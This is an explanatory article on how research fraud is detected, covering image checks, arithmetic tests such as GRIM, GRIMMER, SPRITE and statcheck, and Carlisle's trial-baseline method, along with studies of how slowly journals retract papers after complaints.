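Luo and colleagues want journals to require uncropped originals with every submission, such as the full blot or a time-stamped photograph. Staff would check the metadata that cameras store in their files, and reviewers would look for biological impossibilities. The nanomaterials group also wants papers to include the files produced by the instrument, which are much harder to fake than a picture in a PDF.

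An original file lets an editor see what the authors changed. It could show whether the AI tool in the fire case altered only the ruler. Asking for the original also exposes a forger who has only the finished picture and cannot produce a convincing file. Hartung and colleagues add that requiring authors to submit originals seems to deter fraud.

Missing original files do not prove that an image is fake. Laboratories close, and funders require researchers to keep records only for a limited time. Hidden file information is also easy to lose by accident, for instance by taking a screenshot. Receiving a file does not prove that an image is genuine either, since an author can forge an "original", as the modern type in the supposed 1950s documents on Italian managers suggests. A genuine, unaltered photograph can also be labelled with the wrong experiment.

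Rossner therefore thinks universities should store raw data where nobody can modify or delete it. This would make it harder to invent a file after a complaint, though a researcher could still label a sample dishonestly. Repeating the experiment tests the result itself, but it is expensive and hard to fund.

Quinn Besford, who leads the Dresden group, also wants journals and reviewers to stop demanding perfect pictures. "The community needs to get back to appreciating dirt," he told Chemistry World. In the fire case, a crooked ruler in the picture would not have mattered.

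### How many published figures are fake?

There seems to be no sound estimate of how common such figures are. Gosselin assumed a rate of one in 200 to illustrate the arithmetic. The image specialist Elisabeth Bik told Advanced Science News, in *Image fraud gets a boost from AI*, that she had seen papers with apparently "completely fake western blots" since about 2017 or 2018. Her experience makes this worth taking seriously, but it is an impression and doesn't include a rate.

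Researchers could try the approach that worked for marker words. They would run a detector on figures from before image generators existed to measure its false alarm rate, then check whether it flags a larger share of figures in recent papers. To estimate the number of fakes from that increase, they would also need to know what share of fakes the detector catches. In published tests that share has ranged from none to nearly all, depending on the detector and the generator, and nobody knows which generators dishonest authors use.

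## How can arithmetic show that reported numbers are impossible?

Answers given in whole numbers add up to a whole number, so a group of a given size cannot produce every average. Without seeing the data, a reader can check whether a reported average is possible. Two researchers first tried this on psychology papers and found at least one impossible average in about half of the papers they could test. Most of the causes they traced were reporting errors. Fabrication is easier to find in raw data. An editor at an anaesthesia journal found false data in 44% of the clinical trials for which he had each patient's records, although the journal had not chosen those trials at random.

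### The GRIM test

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes an invented study in which 28 people rate how strongly they believe that pigs can fly, using whole numbers from 1 to 7. The mean (average) rating is reported as 5.19. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, so the ratings should add up to about 145. But a total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18, and 146 gives 5.21. No total gives 5.19, so either the mean or the number of people is wrong.

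GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". With 28 people, the mean can change only in steps of 1/28, or about 0.036. Only 28 of the 100 endings from .00 to .99 can occur, so a random error has a 72% chance of producing an impossible one. With 75 people, the chance falls to 25%. With 100 or more, practically every ending can occur, so the test can't detect errors.

Some scores are themselves averages of several questions, which makes the steps finer. In general, the test can find errors only if

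N × L < 10^D

where N is the number of people, L is the number of questions averaged into each score, and D is the number of decimals in the reported mean. Twenty-five people answering five questions already put a two-decimal mean out of reach.

The limit is less severe than it looks because psychologists usually report means for smaller subgroups. Errors are also easier to detect when a paper contains several. If six means from groups of 75 are all wrong, the chance that all six look possible is only 18%. Percentages with one decimal can be tested in groups of up to 1,000. For instance, 29.1% of 847 people is impossible, because 246 people is 29.0% and 247 is 29.2%.

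### How many papers failed, and why

Brown and Heathers looked at 260 articles in three leading psychology journals, all containing the word "Likert", the name for this kind of rating scale. They could test only 71. Of these, 36 (51%) had at least one impossible mean or percentage, and 16 had substantial problems. The 36 are 14% of all 260 articles, but the 189 they could not test may also contain errors.

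Brown and Heathers then asked for the data behind the 21 most serious cases. They received data for nine, and all nine articles contained reporting errors. Some authors had given a sample size that included people they later left out of the analysis, or had overlooked missing answers. One had selected the wrong cells in an Excel formula, so that the mean of one group was counted as a participant in the other. Brown and Heathers did not report fraud in any of the nine. But authors with something to hide are presumably less willing to share data, so the other 12 articles may have had worse problems.

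A paper's test statistic, which measures how far apart two groups are, can help to distinguish a mistyped mean from something more serious. Software calculates the statistic from the data, so if an author types a mean of 5.36 as 5.63, the statistic will not match the printed mean. If the statistic exactly matches an impossible mean, someone may have made up the mean and entered it into an online calculator.

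A careless user can also draw wrong conclusions from the test. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments suggesting that men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic judged several of the reported means impossible, assuming that each man gave one rating per smell. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of those means possible. Ages cause similar trouble because some researchers record them with decimals. Leaving off a final zero also causes trouble, since for 16 people a mean of 3.4 is possible but 3.40 is not.

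Whether a reported mean is possible can depend on how it was rounded. In a trial of relaxation for cancer patients, groups of 40 took a test scored in whole numbers, and one reported mean was 5.67. A total of 227 gives a mean of 5.675, which most people would round up to 5.68. A PubPeer commenter called the reported value impossible, and the 2026 paper also reports that it fails the arithmetic check. It would have passed Brown and Heathers' version, which allowed rounding in either direction. The journal later retracted the article after concerns about its data and p-values, so the commenter's suspicion had other support.

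### Standard deviations and whole samples

A test called GRIMMER applies the same idea to the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers are spread. Suppose ten people answer in whole numbers, and a paper reports a mean of 3.00 and a standard deviation (SD) of 1.00. The answers must add up to 30. The usual formula is

SD² = (sum of the squared answers − total² / N) / (N − 1)

With a total of 30 and an SD of 1.00, the squared answers must add up to 99. A whole number and its square are either both odd or both even, so the total of the answers and the total of their squares must also be both odd or both even. Since 30 is even and 99 is odd, no ten whole-number answers can produce these results.

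This mismatch could also have an innocent explanation, because some programs divide by N instead of N − 1 when they calculate a standard deviation. The squares of the answers would then add up to 100, which fits five answers of 2 and five of 4. Anyone who uses GRIMMER therefore needs to know which formula produced the reported standard deviation.

SPRITE, a related method, reconstructs sets of answers that could have produced the published figures. The program starts with a random set that has the published mean. It then repeatedly raises one answer and lowers another by the same amount, which leaves the mean unchanged, until the standard deviation also matches. If many attempts fail, the figures are probably impossible.

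If the program finds a match, a reader can judge whether it is believable. Suppose ten people use a scale from 1 to 7 and the paper reports a mean of 3.00 and a standard deviation of 2.83. The only answers that fit are six 1s, one 3 and three 7s. People might be that divided, but it would be reasonable to ask for the data.

### Recalculating p-values

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Psychology papers usually report the p-value with the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, a number that depends on the sample size. Those two numbers determine the p-value, so a program can recalculate it.

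The program statcheck recalculates p-values from the reported test statistics and degrees of freedom, allowing for rounding. If a paper reports t = 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom and p < 0.05, the recalculated p-value is 0.055, which looks like an error. But the unrounded t could have been as high as 2.05, which gives p = 0.0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 258,105 p-values from 16,695 articles in eight journals. Half of the articles had at least one p-value that did not match its test statistic. One in eight had a mismatch that changed whether the result was significant. These gross errors were more common in results reported as significant. Dishonesty could explain this, but authors may also recheck disappointing results more carefully than welcome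 ones.

The rates per article are high partly because an article can contain a dozen or more results. In 49 articles that other researchers had checked by hand, only 4.3% of individual p-values were inconsistent, and 0.9% were grossly inconsistent.

In the same 49 articles, statcheck found about two thirds of the results that people had found, because it needs a standard format and usually cannot read tables. It marked 7.2% of results as inconsistent, compared with 4.3% by hand. Part of the difference arose because statcheck counts "p = .000" as an error, since a p-value cannot be exactly zero. The program also does not recognise valid adjustments for running many tests. For gross errors the two methods nearly agreed, at 1.0% and 0.9%, so the figure of one in eight articles is more reliable than the figure of one half. *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024) rejects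 the program even for routine checks.

### Are the groups in a trial too alike?

Researchers in a randomised trial assign patients to treatments at random, so the groups should differ slightly in age, weight and other characteristics before treatment starts. Someone who invents these figures can easily make the groups too similar or too different.

The British anaesthetist John Carlisle developed a method for calculating how likely chance is to produce the reported difference between groups in each characteristic, then combining the results into one probability for the trial. If the trials are sound, these probabilities should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 5% below 0.05 and 5% above 0.95. According to Retraction Watch (2017), his early work helped to reveal that much of the research by another anaesthetist, Yoshitaka Fujii, was fraudulent. Journals have retracted more than 170 of Fujii's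 papers.

In *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017), Carlisle applied the method to 5,087 trials from eight medical journals. Of the 72 trials that journals had already retracted, 43% had extreme values, compared with 15.2% of the rest, which is still about 1.5 times the share expected by chance. He listed fraud, honest error, poor methods and correlation between characteristics as possible causes. Tall people tend to be heavy, for instance, so if chance puts more of them in one group, both height and weight will differ between groups, and the method counts this as two separate coincidences.

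Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables*, tested how much these explanations matter. They examined 568 trials on any medical subject that PubMed added in February 2022 and found extreme values in 26.2%. The groups were too different in 18.3% of the trials and too alike in 7.9%, whereas chance would produce 5% of each. Authors sometimes confuse the standard deviation with the standard error, which is smaller, and allowing for this reduced the total to 20.6%.

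Correlation made a larger difference. When Klang and Olsson assumed a moderate correlation of 0.4 between all characteristics, the total fell to 17.1% and the excess of groups that were too alike disappeared. At 0.8, the total was no higher than expected by chance, but the groups were still too different in 8.1% of the trials, against an expected 5%. They consider such a strong correlation between all characteristics unlikely. More trials than expected probably do have something wrong with their starting figures, but the excess is smaller than it appears from the headline figure.

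In *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs*, Levayer and colleagues found no sign of widespread problems with randomisation in trials of spinal treatments, and concluded that readers could generally assume such trials were genuine. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* objects that published figures can reveal errors or improbable data, but that only an investigation can establish whether fraud was the cause. On that view, finding no anomalies in the figures doesn't prove that a trial was genuine either.

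The retraction of PREDIMED, a large trial of the Mediterranean diet, supports caution about inferring deceit from improbable figures. The *New England Journal of Medicine* investigated the trial because the probability of its starting figures was less than one in a billion trillion. The journal retracted the paper, and its authors published a revised version. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, attributes all the false data he had detected until then to deceit, except PREDIMED's.

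### What patient data reveal

Carlisle, who was also an editor at *Anaesthesia*, checked all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them he had individual patient data, usually a spreadsheet with a row for each patient. He looked for copied blocks, impossible values and wrong calculations. He called a trial a "zombie" if it had enough false data to justify retraction after publication.

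| Trials | Number | With false data | Fatally flawed ("zombie") |
|---|---|---|---|
| With individual patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without it | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| All | 526 | 73 (14%) | 43 (8%) |

The gap between 44% and 2% exaggerates the effect of having the data. Until March 2019 the journal asked for spreadsheets only when a trial looked suspicious. It then asked for them routinely, but only for trials from seven countries with many submissions. So 44% is not an estimate for trials in general.

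The change of policy is better evidence. The share of trials with patient data rose from 5% to 65%, and the share in which Carlisle found false data rose from 4% to 29%. Authors are unlikely to have become so much less reliable so suddenly, so he had probably missed most of the false data before. His check of the starting figures would not have been enough, because it gave unremarkable results for 61 of the 73 trials with false data.

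Checking a trial is slow even with a spreadsheet of its patient data. Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on the spreadsheet for one trial, which the journal had already published, and noticed copied segments only after sorting the patients by age, height and weight. Occasionally, a problem is visible in the manuscript alone. One trial reported 32 rates, such as 26 or 66 patients out of 100, and the number of patients was even in all 32.

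Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 of the trials from the later period. Patient data were available for all 35 trials that would have warranted retraction. The researchers could not reliably identify these 35 from other features, such as the number of authors. They relied on the journal's original investigations, so their study is not independent confirmation.

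Carlisle says the most important problem with his study is that his classification was subjective. He was more suspicious of authors who had submitted false data before, and he wondered whether he had also searched harder for false data in trials from China and Egypt. "False" did not always mean fraudulent, and the journal published two of the trials after working with the authors to correct what seemed to be minor, unintentional errors.

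### A study of procrastination

Raw data also led to the retraction of a well-known psychology paper in September 2026. In 2002, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported in *Psychological Science* that people perform better with evenly spaced deadlines than with deadlines they set themselves. In 2006, Ariely sent the data to Kyle Hyndman, then a graduate student. Hyndman and a fellow economist later repeated one of the experiments and did not get the same result. They passed the files to the three researchers who run the blog Data Colada.

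In that experiment, 60 people each proofread three documents. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) found in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* that 18 of the 20 people with a single final deadline had a "twin", someone who had corrected exactly the same number of errors in each document. The twins' identification numbers were always ten apart. Participants had also estimated how many minutes they spent on each document. People usually round such estimates. When Hyndman repeated the experiment, 85% of the estimates were round numbers, but in the original data only 11.7% were, about what chance would produce.

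A reader could not have seen any of this in the published averages. GRIM could not have checked an average such as 136.1 corrections from 20 people, because with one decimal place it only works for samples of fewer than ten.

The other experiment compared the grades of students on a management course. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, the bloggers worked out that a student's final grade was the average of five marks, with full marks for participation. This rule gave the right grade for 36 of the 49 students who had set their own deadlines. The other 13 grades were off by whole numbers, such as 10 or 20 points, and 12 of the 13 differences supported the idea that spreading out deadlines helps.

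An earlier draft from 2001 provided the strongest evidence. The bloggers obtained the test statistic printed in the draft, 2.92, when they used the recalculated grades, and the published one, 3.03, when they used the grades in the file. The draft did not contain the analysis that depended on the 13 changes, and a reviewer had asked the authors to add it. So someone almost certainly altered the grades between the two versions.

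The files do not establish who was responsible. Wertenbroch says he never had access to the data, found the evidence of tampering convincing and asked the journal to retract the paper. In 2024 Ariely argued that the files might not be the real data, but they reproduce the paper's averages. In *An Update* (2026), he acknowledged "serious anomalies" and wrote that he could not explain them from his records or memory. The editor, Simine Vazire, said in Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* that the failed replication alone had not been a reason to consider retraction.

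### Checklists for medical trials

Doctors often rely on systematic reviews, which combine the results of all the trials on a question. Reviewers seldom have patient data for those trials, so some now use a checklist to decide which to trust. One checklist, TRACT, covers a trial's governance, authors, timetable and drop-out rate, and whether its treatment use, starting figures and outcomes are plausible. Reviewers rate each of these seven parts as raising no concerns, some concerns or major concerns. Another checklist, INSPECT-SR, is specifically for systematic reviews.

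These checks can remove a large part of the evidence. Shivantha, Au and colleagues (2025), in *Publishers' Response to Post-Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, describe a study that applied an older screening tool to 374 trials in 18 reviews by Cochrane, the medical evidence organisation. The study concluded that 95 of the trials (25%) merited exclusion. Leaving them out changed 14 of the reviews and made an important difference to the conclusions or their implications in six. An international guideline on polycystic ovary syndrome, a common hormonal disorder, excluded 45% of the eligible trials for failing its trustworthiness criteria.

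Neither figure measures how often trials are fabricated, because checklists can miss careful forgeries and flag genuine trials with poor paperwork. Excluding genuine trials may also leave too little evidence to guide treatment. But waiting for retractions could leave unreliable trials in use for years, as journals had reached a decision on fewer than a third of the 891 suspect papers that Shivantha's team had reported to them. One US medical society excluded a trial that the journal had only corrected, and then reversed its advice to give a thyroid hormone to some women with infertility.

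### Can AI find the errors?

Arithmetic tests apply only to certain numbers, while a language model can look for mistakes anywhere in a paper. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports a test in which three freely downloadable models were given the full text of articles from eight MDPI journals and asked whether each contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost all of them, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for over 90% in six of the journals. The answer depended much more on the model than on the journal. Some of the articles probably did contain errors, so these figures are not false-alarm rates, but an editor cannot use such answers to decide which papers to investigate.

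Researchers need papers with known errors to measure how many errors a model misses. Xi, Rao and Payan (2025), in *FLAWS*, created 713 test cases by having language models insert an error that undermines one of a paper's main claims. Another model then has to identify and locate the error. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones authors make.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured false alarms by running AI systems on clean copies of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, then having a panel judge the problems the systems reported. On the astrophysics papers, fewer than 9% of each system's reports were clearly false, except for two systems built on open-weight models. On the machine learning papers, the share was below 10% for six of the nine systems and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the other three. The panel counted ambiguous reports separately,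 so the share that would waste an editor's time could be higher.

The percentage of false alarms also depends on how many other points a system raises. GPT-5.5 raised 131 points about the 15 machine learning papers, of which 12 (9%) were clearly false. With more structured instructions it raised 69, of which nine (13%) were false. The rate rose even though there were fewer false alarms, because the model made fewer general comments, which are rarely wrong. In both cases there was less than one clearly false alarm per paper on average, but an editor would have had to check every point to find them.

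## How many reported papers are retracted, and how long does it take?

Between 2017 and 2024, a group of researchers reported 891 suspect papers, most of them on women's health, to journals. By April 2024 the journals had retracted 152 (17%) and had yet to decide on 628 (70%). They had retracted about half of the papers reported before 2021. The estimated median wait for a decision was 38 months.

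### Two ways to time a retraction

One way to measure how long the process takes is to count from the day a journal publishes a paper to the day the paper is retracted, which includes the time before anyone noticed a problem. The other is to count from the day someone complains to the day the journal decides, whatever the decision, which measures how quickly journals respond.

Published medians are about 18 to 22 months from publication to retraction but 38 months from complaint to decision, even though the first period usually contains the second. The studies cover different papers, which may explain some of this. A more important reason is that studies of time to retraction include only retracted papers, so they leave out a paper if the journal has ignored a complaint about it for ten years.

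### From publication to retraction

Vettori and Iudici (2026), in *Retractions in Rheumatology*, examined 381 retracted papers on arthritis and related diseases. The median time from publication to retraction was 18 months. A quarter were retracted within nine months, but 31% took more than three years and 18% more than five. The median was 17 months for 15,308 retracted papers in other areas of medicine.

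Zhu, Jia and Leung (2024), in *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, found a median of 22 months from publication to retraction for papers on microRNAs, small molecules that help to control genes. Joëts and Mignon (2025), in *Slaying the Undead*, found a similar median of 640 days, or 21 months, for 25,480 retracted articles across all fields. The mean was nearly three years because some papers took far longer than the rest, including one retracted 81 years after publication.

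Joëts and Mignon also compared how long retraction took for different reasons, allowing for differences such as the year of publication and the authors' region. Papers with data problems took 51% longer to retract than papers withdrawn without a specific reason, while papers with faulty references took 17% less time. Joëts and Mignon suggest that data problems take longer to investigate because someone may have to check the raw data or repeat the analysis. But these times also include the period before anyone complained. The blog post *The long persistence of retracted 'zombie' papers* (2026) points out that readers can often spot bad references at once, whereas data problems may be found only after someone redoes the analysis.

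In rheumatology, retractions for misconduct took a median of 18 months, compared with 13 for data errors. Retractions for plagiarism, fake peer review and missing patient consent were relatively quick, while those for duplication and authorship problems took longer. Papers with obvious faults can be retracted much faster. The few retracted papers containing chatbot text were retracted after a median of 50 days.

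It is hard to tell from such data whether journals are getting faster at retracting papers. Joëts and Mignon found that the time to retraction fell by 7% with each later year of publication, and they credit closer scrutiny. But their data end in 2023, so a paper published in 2021 could be included only if its journal retracted it within three years. Any slower retractions are missing from the data, which makes retractions of recent papers look faster than they are.

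*Retractions Occurring More Quickly* (Palmer, 2013) described an earlier study in which the average time to retraction fell from about 50 months before 2002 to 24 months since then. The researchers warned of the same problem, that some recent papers needing retraction might not have been identified yet. In rheumatology, Vettori and Iudici found no clear trend, with medians of 21 months for 2000–2009, 16 for 2010–2019 and 17 for 2020–2023.

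### Counting the papers still waiting

To measure how long journals take to respond, researchers need a list of complaints that includes unanswered ones. Shivantha and colleagues had such a list because they had made the complaints. They found suspect papers while preparing medical reviews and guidelines, checking other work by authors with known problems, and following new trials. They wrote to 206 journals, asked them to follow COPE's procedures, and wrote again if they had no reply or no news after six months.

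The journals reached decisions on 263 papers. They retracted 152, published expressions of concern on 75, corrected six and took no action on 30. Shivantha and colleagues count an expression of concern as a decision, although it can be temporary.

The median time for these 263 papers alone would be too short, because slow cases are more likely to be still pending. Counting the pending cases as if they had ended on the last day of the study would also make the waits too short. The usual solution is a Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each pending case as undecided for as long as anyone has followed it. Medical researchers use this method to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

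Suppose readers have reported 100 papers, 60 of them three years ago and 40 one year ago.

- In the first year after each complaint, journals decide on 10 of the 100 papers, including six of the older group. That leaves 90% waiting.
- Only the older group has had a second year. Of its 54 papers still waiting, journals decide on 18, or a third. The estimated share still waiting falls by a third, from 90% to 60%.
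- In the third year, journals decide on 12 of the remaining 36, again a third. The share still waiting falls to 40%.

The share of papers still waiting for a decision drops below half during the third year, so the median falls in that year. Journals have decided on only 40 of the 100 papers, but the method can still estimate when half will have a decision. The median for those 40 papers alone would fall in the second year.

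Shivantha and colleagues used this method to get their median of 38 months. Their abstract gives it as the median "for articles with a decision", but according to their methods section, it also accounts for pending papers. They found that journals had decided on only 13% of papers within a year of the complaint.

Joëts and Mignon also drew a Kaplan–Meier curve, but every paper in their sample had already been retracted. With no pending cases for the method to account for, the curve shows only how long those papers took to be retracted, not how likely a bad paper is to be retracted.

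### Older complaints and newer ones

The 17% retraction rate is low partly because many of the complaints were recent. The table groups the 891 papers by the year Shivantha's team first wrote to the journal. It leaves out the 36 papers that journals corrected or decided needed no action.

| First complaint | Papers | Retracted | Expression of concern | No decision by April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
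| 2017–2020 | 83 | 41 (49%) | 22 (27%) | 17 (20%) |
| 2021 | 187 | 64 (34%) | 18 (10%) | 96 (51%) |
| 2022 | 351 | 39 (11%) | 27 (8%) | 273 (78%) |
| 2023 | 199 | 8 (4%) | 8 (4%) | 171 (86%) |
| January–April 2024 | 71 | 0 | 0 | 71 (100%) |

The complaints in the 2021 row were between 28 and 40 months old when the study ended, and journals had decided on almost half of them, which fits the estimated median of 38 months. But any estimate beyond 28 months depends entirely on the 270 papers in the first two rows. The team sent far more complaints in 2022 than in any earlier year. If journals handle these more slowly, the median wait will turn out to be longer than 38 months.

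Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, cite a shorter estimate from other research, a median of 22.1 months from a complaint to the journal's first correction. A first correction can come well before a final decision, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

### Were the complaints justified?

The people who made the complaints also wrote the study, and they call the system "inefficient and ineffective". They chose which papers to report and judged them suspect. Anyone can easily check the number of retractions, but the claim that journals are failing depends on whether the 628 undecided papers are unreliable.

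Most decisions so far support the team. Journals retracted or issued expressions of concern for 227 of the 263 papers they decided on (86%). The reason was false data in 134 of these cases (59%, not the 69% printed in the article) and plagiarism in another 43.

The rate could be lower among the undecided papers if journals deal with the most obvious cases first. Shivantha and colleagues doubt that they do. They describe six simple cases in which they think an expression of concern should have taken no more than two weeks, but journals had done nothing. Their counts also give some support for this doubt. Journals decided to take no action in 12 of the 28 decisions on papers reported in 2023, which were necessarily quick, compared with 18 of the 235 decisions on papers reported earlier. So the quickest decisions were often dismissals, though the later complaints may also have been weaker.

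The results may not apply to complaints in general. Authors in Egypt wrote 674 of the 891 papers, and nearly all the papers came from one area of medicine. Even within the sample, journals had decided on 36% of the randomised trials but 20% of the observational studies, in which researchers follow patients without assigning treatments.

The study includes BJOG, the journal that published it, as an example of delay. The journal at first refused to investigate a trial of a drug to delay premature labour, then retracted the trial 21 months after the first complaint.

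### How publishers compare

The table shows the six publishers with the most decisions, using the counts of individual outcomes.

| Publisher | Papers reported | Decided | Retracted | Expression of concern | Estimated median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 204 | 61 (30%) | 43 | 10 | 42 months |
| Taylor & Francis | 170 | 71 (42%) | 50 | 20 | 28 months |
| Springer | 154 | 50 (32%) | 26 | 18 | 25 months |
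| Wiley Blackwell | 125 | 37 (30%) | 17 | 8 | 34 months |
| Wolters Kluwer | 45 | 22 (49%) | 5 | 14 | 18 months |
| Karger | 9 | 7 (78%) | 2 | 4 | 7 months |
| 74 others | 184 | 15 (8%) | 9 | 1 | not given |

The big publishers were slow, but most of the others had decided on hardly any of their papers. This probably explains why the overall median of 38 months is longer than the median for every publisher in the table except Elsevier. Termedia had decided on none of its 11 papers, and journals based in the Middle East had decided on none of their 46.

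Publishers' decisions also differed. Taylor & Francis retracted 50 papers and found only one that needed no action, whereas Wiley Blackwell took no action on 11 of the 37 it decided on. Wolters Kluwer mostly used expressions of concern. Some of the differences between publishers may be due to their having received different papers. Karger's short median is based on only nine papers.

Two contraception journals handled their reported papers very differently. The *European Journal of Contraception & Reproductive Health Care* had decided on 19 of its 24 reported papers and retracted 18 of them, while *Contraception* had decided on none of its 11. Shivantha and colleagues think it unlikely that authors sent all their bad papers to one journal and their good ones to others.

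### One complaint to 65 journals

The comparison would be fairer if every journal received the same complaint on the same day. Andrew Grey, the Auckland sleuth who wanted COPE to set a deadline, came close to this in July 2019, when he, Alison Avenell and Mark Bolland wrote to 20 publishers and 65 journals about 172 clinical trials by a single research group.

The concerns were similar for all the trials. In a letter in The BMJ's *Rapid responses*, the three researchers list treatment groups that random assignment could not have produced, an implausible pattern of patients dropping out, contradictory numbers of participants, and more research than one team could plausibly have done. Many papers also did not match the trials' registration records, some of which changed wholesale after the complaint.

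More than five years later, journals had retracted 22 (14%) of the 157 trials covered by Web of Science. Medical reviews and guidelines had cited the other 135 many times. Even among papers reported before 2021, journals had retracted only about half in Shivantha's study.

Grey reports in *Publishers' responses to integrity concerns are inadequate* that other warnings, which Springer Nature called "editors notes" and Thieme called "notes of concern", did not appear in PubMed and were therefore almost invisible. No journal or publisher answered the concerns point by point. Avenell, Grey and Bolland report in *Correcting academic publications. Why is it so difficult?* that many of the trials still had no indexed notice after five years.

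Here too, the complainants are reporting on their own complaints. Journals may have found some of the trials sound. But the concerns were much the same for every trial, so it is hard to see why 22 deserved retraction and the other 135 did not, unless journals applied different standards or some had not finished investigating.

### Ten years of Bik's reports

Elisabeth Bik and her colleagues reported the 782 papers with problem images from their 2016 survey to the journals, mostly in 2015. The Scholarly Kitchen reported in May 2016 that journals had retracted six papers, corrected or promised to correct 71, and decided that four needed no action. Bik had not yet heard of any action on the other 700 or so.

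Bik told Science Chronicle (2019) that most of the papers she had reported had still not been corrected and only a small fraction had been retracted, though journals seemed to be getting faster. By April 2026, journals had retracted 177 of the papers, corrected 256 and issued expressions of concern for 42, according to Retraction Watch's *10 years ago, Elisabeth Bik published a preprint heard around the world* (2026). Together, these make up 475 papers, or 61% of those she reported. One of the papers was retracted in 2024, nine years after Bik reported it.

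The other 307 papers had no notice. Some may not need one, since a journal can look at a duplicated image and accept the authors' explanation. Bik said she would have liked the share with a notice to be closer to 100%.

The 177 retractions are 23% of the papers, about twice the rate used in the 2018 estimate that 35,000 papers might need retracting. Using 23% would roughly double that estimate but would not fix its other weaknesses.

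Some sleuths have had quicker results. One speaker at the 2026 World Conference on Research Integrity had reported 25 papers two and a half years earlier, according to notes by Bik (2026). Journals had since retracted 19 of them, ten within a year, corrected one and published an expression of concern about another. Some editors had taken no action because the authors "confirmed there is no overlap". Twenty-five papers are too few to show that journals in general have improved, and the speaker may have picked especially clear cases.

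### From 22 hours to 13 years

Individual cases vary enormously:

- **22 hours.** In August 2025 a journal retracted a paper less than a day after a sleuth pointed out a duplicated image, and the authors agreed to the retraction, as reported in Retraction Watch's *Journal issues speedy retraction in less than a day for 'inadvertent mistake'*.
- **Under four months.** A sleuth reported a paper to a Wiley journal on 28 December 2024 and the journal retracted it on 8 April 2025, which Wiley called "quite standard" in Retraction Watch's *Paper with duplicated images retracted four months after concerns were raised*.
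- **13 years.** Researchers in Ireland asked Elsevier in April 2012 to retract five of their own papers, but two stayed unretracted until August 2025 and a third was still waiting, according to Retraction Watch's *Authors asked Elsevier to retract papers in 2012* (2025).

The Wiley case also shows that the measured wait depends on what counts as a complaint. Someone questioned the paper on PubPeer in 2021, about four years before it was retracted, but nobody is known to have told the journal until the sleuth's email.

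The UK House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Reproducibility and Research Integrity* (2023) said that correcting or retracting a paper "should not take longer than two months". If the two months start with the complaint, even the case that Wiley considered standard took longer. Shivantha's team found that journals missed a 12-month limit for 87% of papers.

Two months is probably too short for a contested case, because editors following COPE's image flowchart can wait three to six months between reminders. Grey proposes six months, the same limit the National Academies committee set for nearly all complaints about a single paper.

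Shivantha and colleagues want journals to publish an expression of concern after their first look at a complaint, so that doctors know to be careful while the investigation continues. Of the 887 retracted microRNA papers that Zhu and colleagues studied, however, only 40 had received a correction or expression of concern before retraction. Those 40 were retracted a median of about nine months after that notice.

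## Who makes a journal act, and what holds it up?

Readers outside the journal often find the problem first. Of 800 highly cited papers that journals retracted or withdrew between 2021 and 2025, 58% already had a comment on PubPeer. Universities also ask for retractions, and journals have left some of those requests unresolved for years. The delays come from slow investigations, authors who object, overstretched staff and fear of lawsuits. Some journals have changed papers without telling anyone.

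### Who commented first

Dorothy Bishop, blogging as deevybee, used the Problematic Paper Screener to find 800 papers that journals had retracted, withdrawn or removed in those five years and that had at least 100 citations. She read the PubPeer comments on all of them, because many comments only record a retraction that has already happened. She had expected 10 to 20% of the papers to have a comment from before the journal acted, but about 460 did, or roughly 58%.

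A few people did much of this work. The ten most prolific commenters with a stable name or pseudonym were each the first to comment on 9 to 50 papers. Together they were the first to comment on 27% of the sample, or nearly half of the papers with an earlier comment. Their real share could be larger, since some sleuths use a new pseudonym for every post.

A PubPeer comment that precedes a retraction did not necessarily cause it. The journal may have acted on an email, a letter from the authors' employer or its own checks. Bishop also had no comparison group of highly cited papers that are still in good standing, some of which must have PubPeer comments too. Her sample leaves out little-cited papers, including many that publishers retracted in batches because they came from paper mills.

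More direct evidence comes from the animal studies of brain haemorrhage in which Aquarius and colleagues found so many duplicated images. They recorded what had prompted each notice, and attributed 16 of the 19 retractions and 46 of the 55 corrections to their own reports. The group had searched this field thoroughly, so the share would be lower elsewhere, but the figures suggest that few of those notices would have appeared by July 2025 without its reports.

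### Social media and the press

Criticism on social media can also come before a retraction. In *Can social media provide early warning of retraction?*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) examined 3,815 tweets about 604 retracted papers and 3,373 tweets about 668 similar unretracted papers. Human readers decided which tweets were critical, counting doubt, sarcasm and mockery as well as accusations. Of the retracted papers, 8.3% had received at least one critical tweet before retraction, compared with 1.5% of the others.

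Zheng and colleagues describe two ways a tweet might lead to a retraction. It can alert an editor to a specific flaw, or people can repost it until the press notices and the journal feels pressure to act. Their figures do not show how often either happens.

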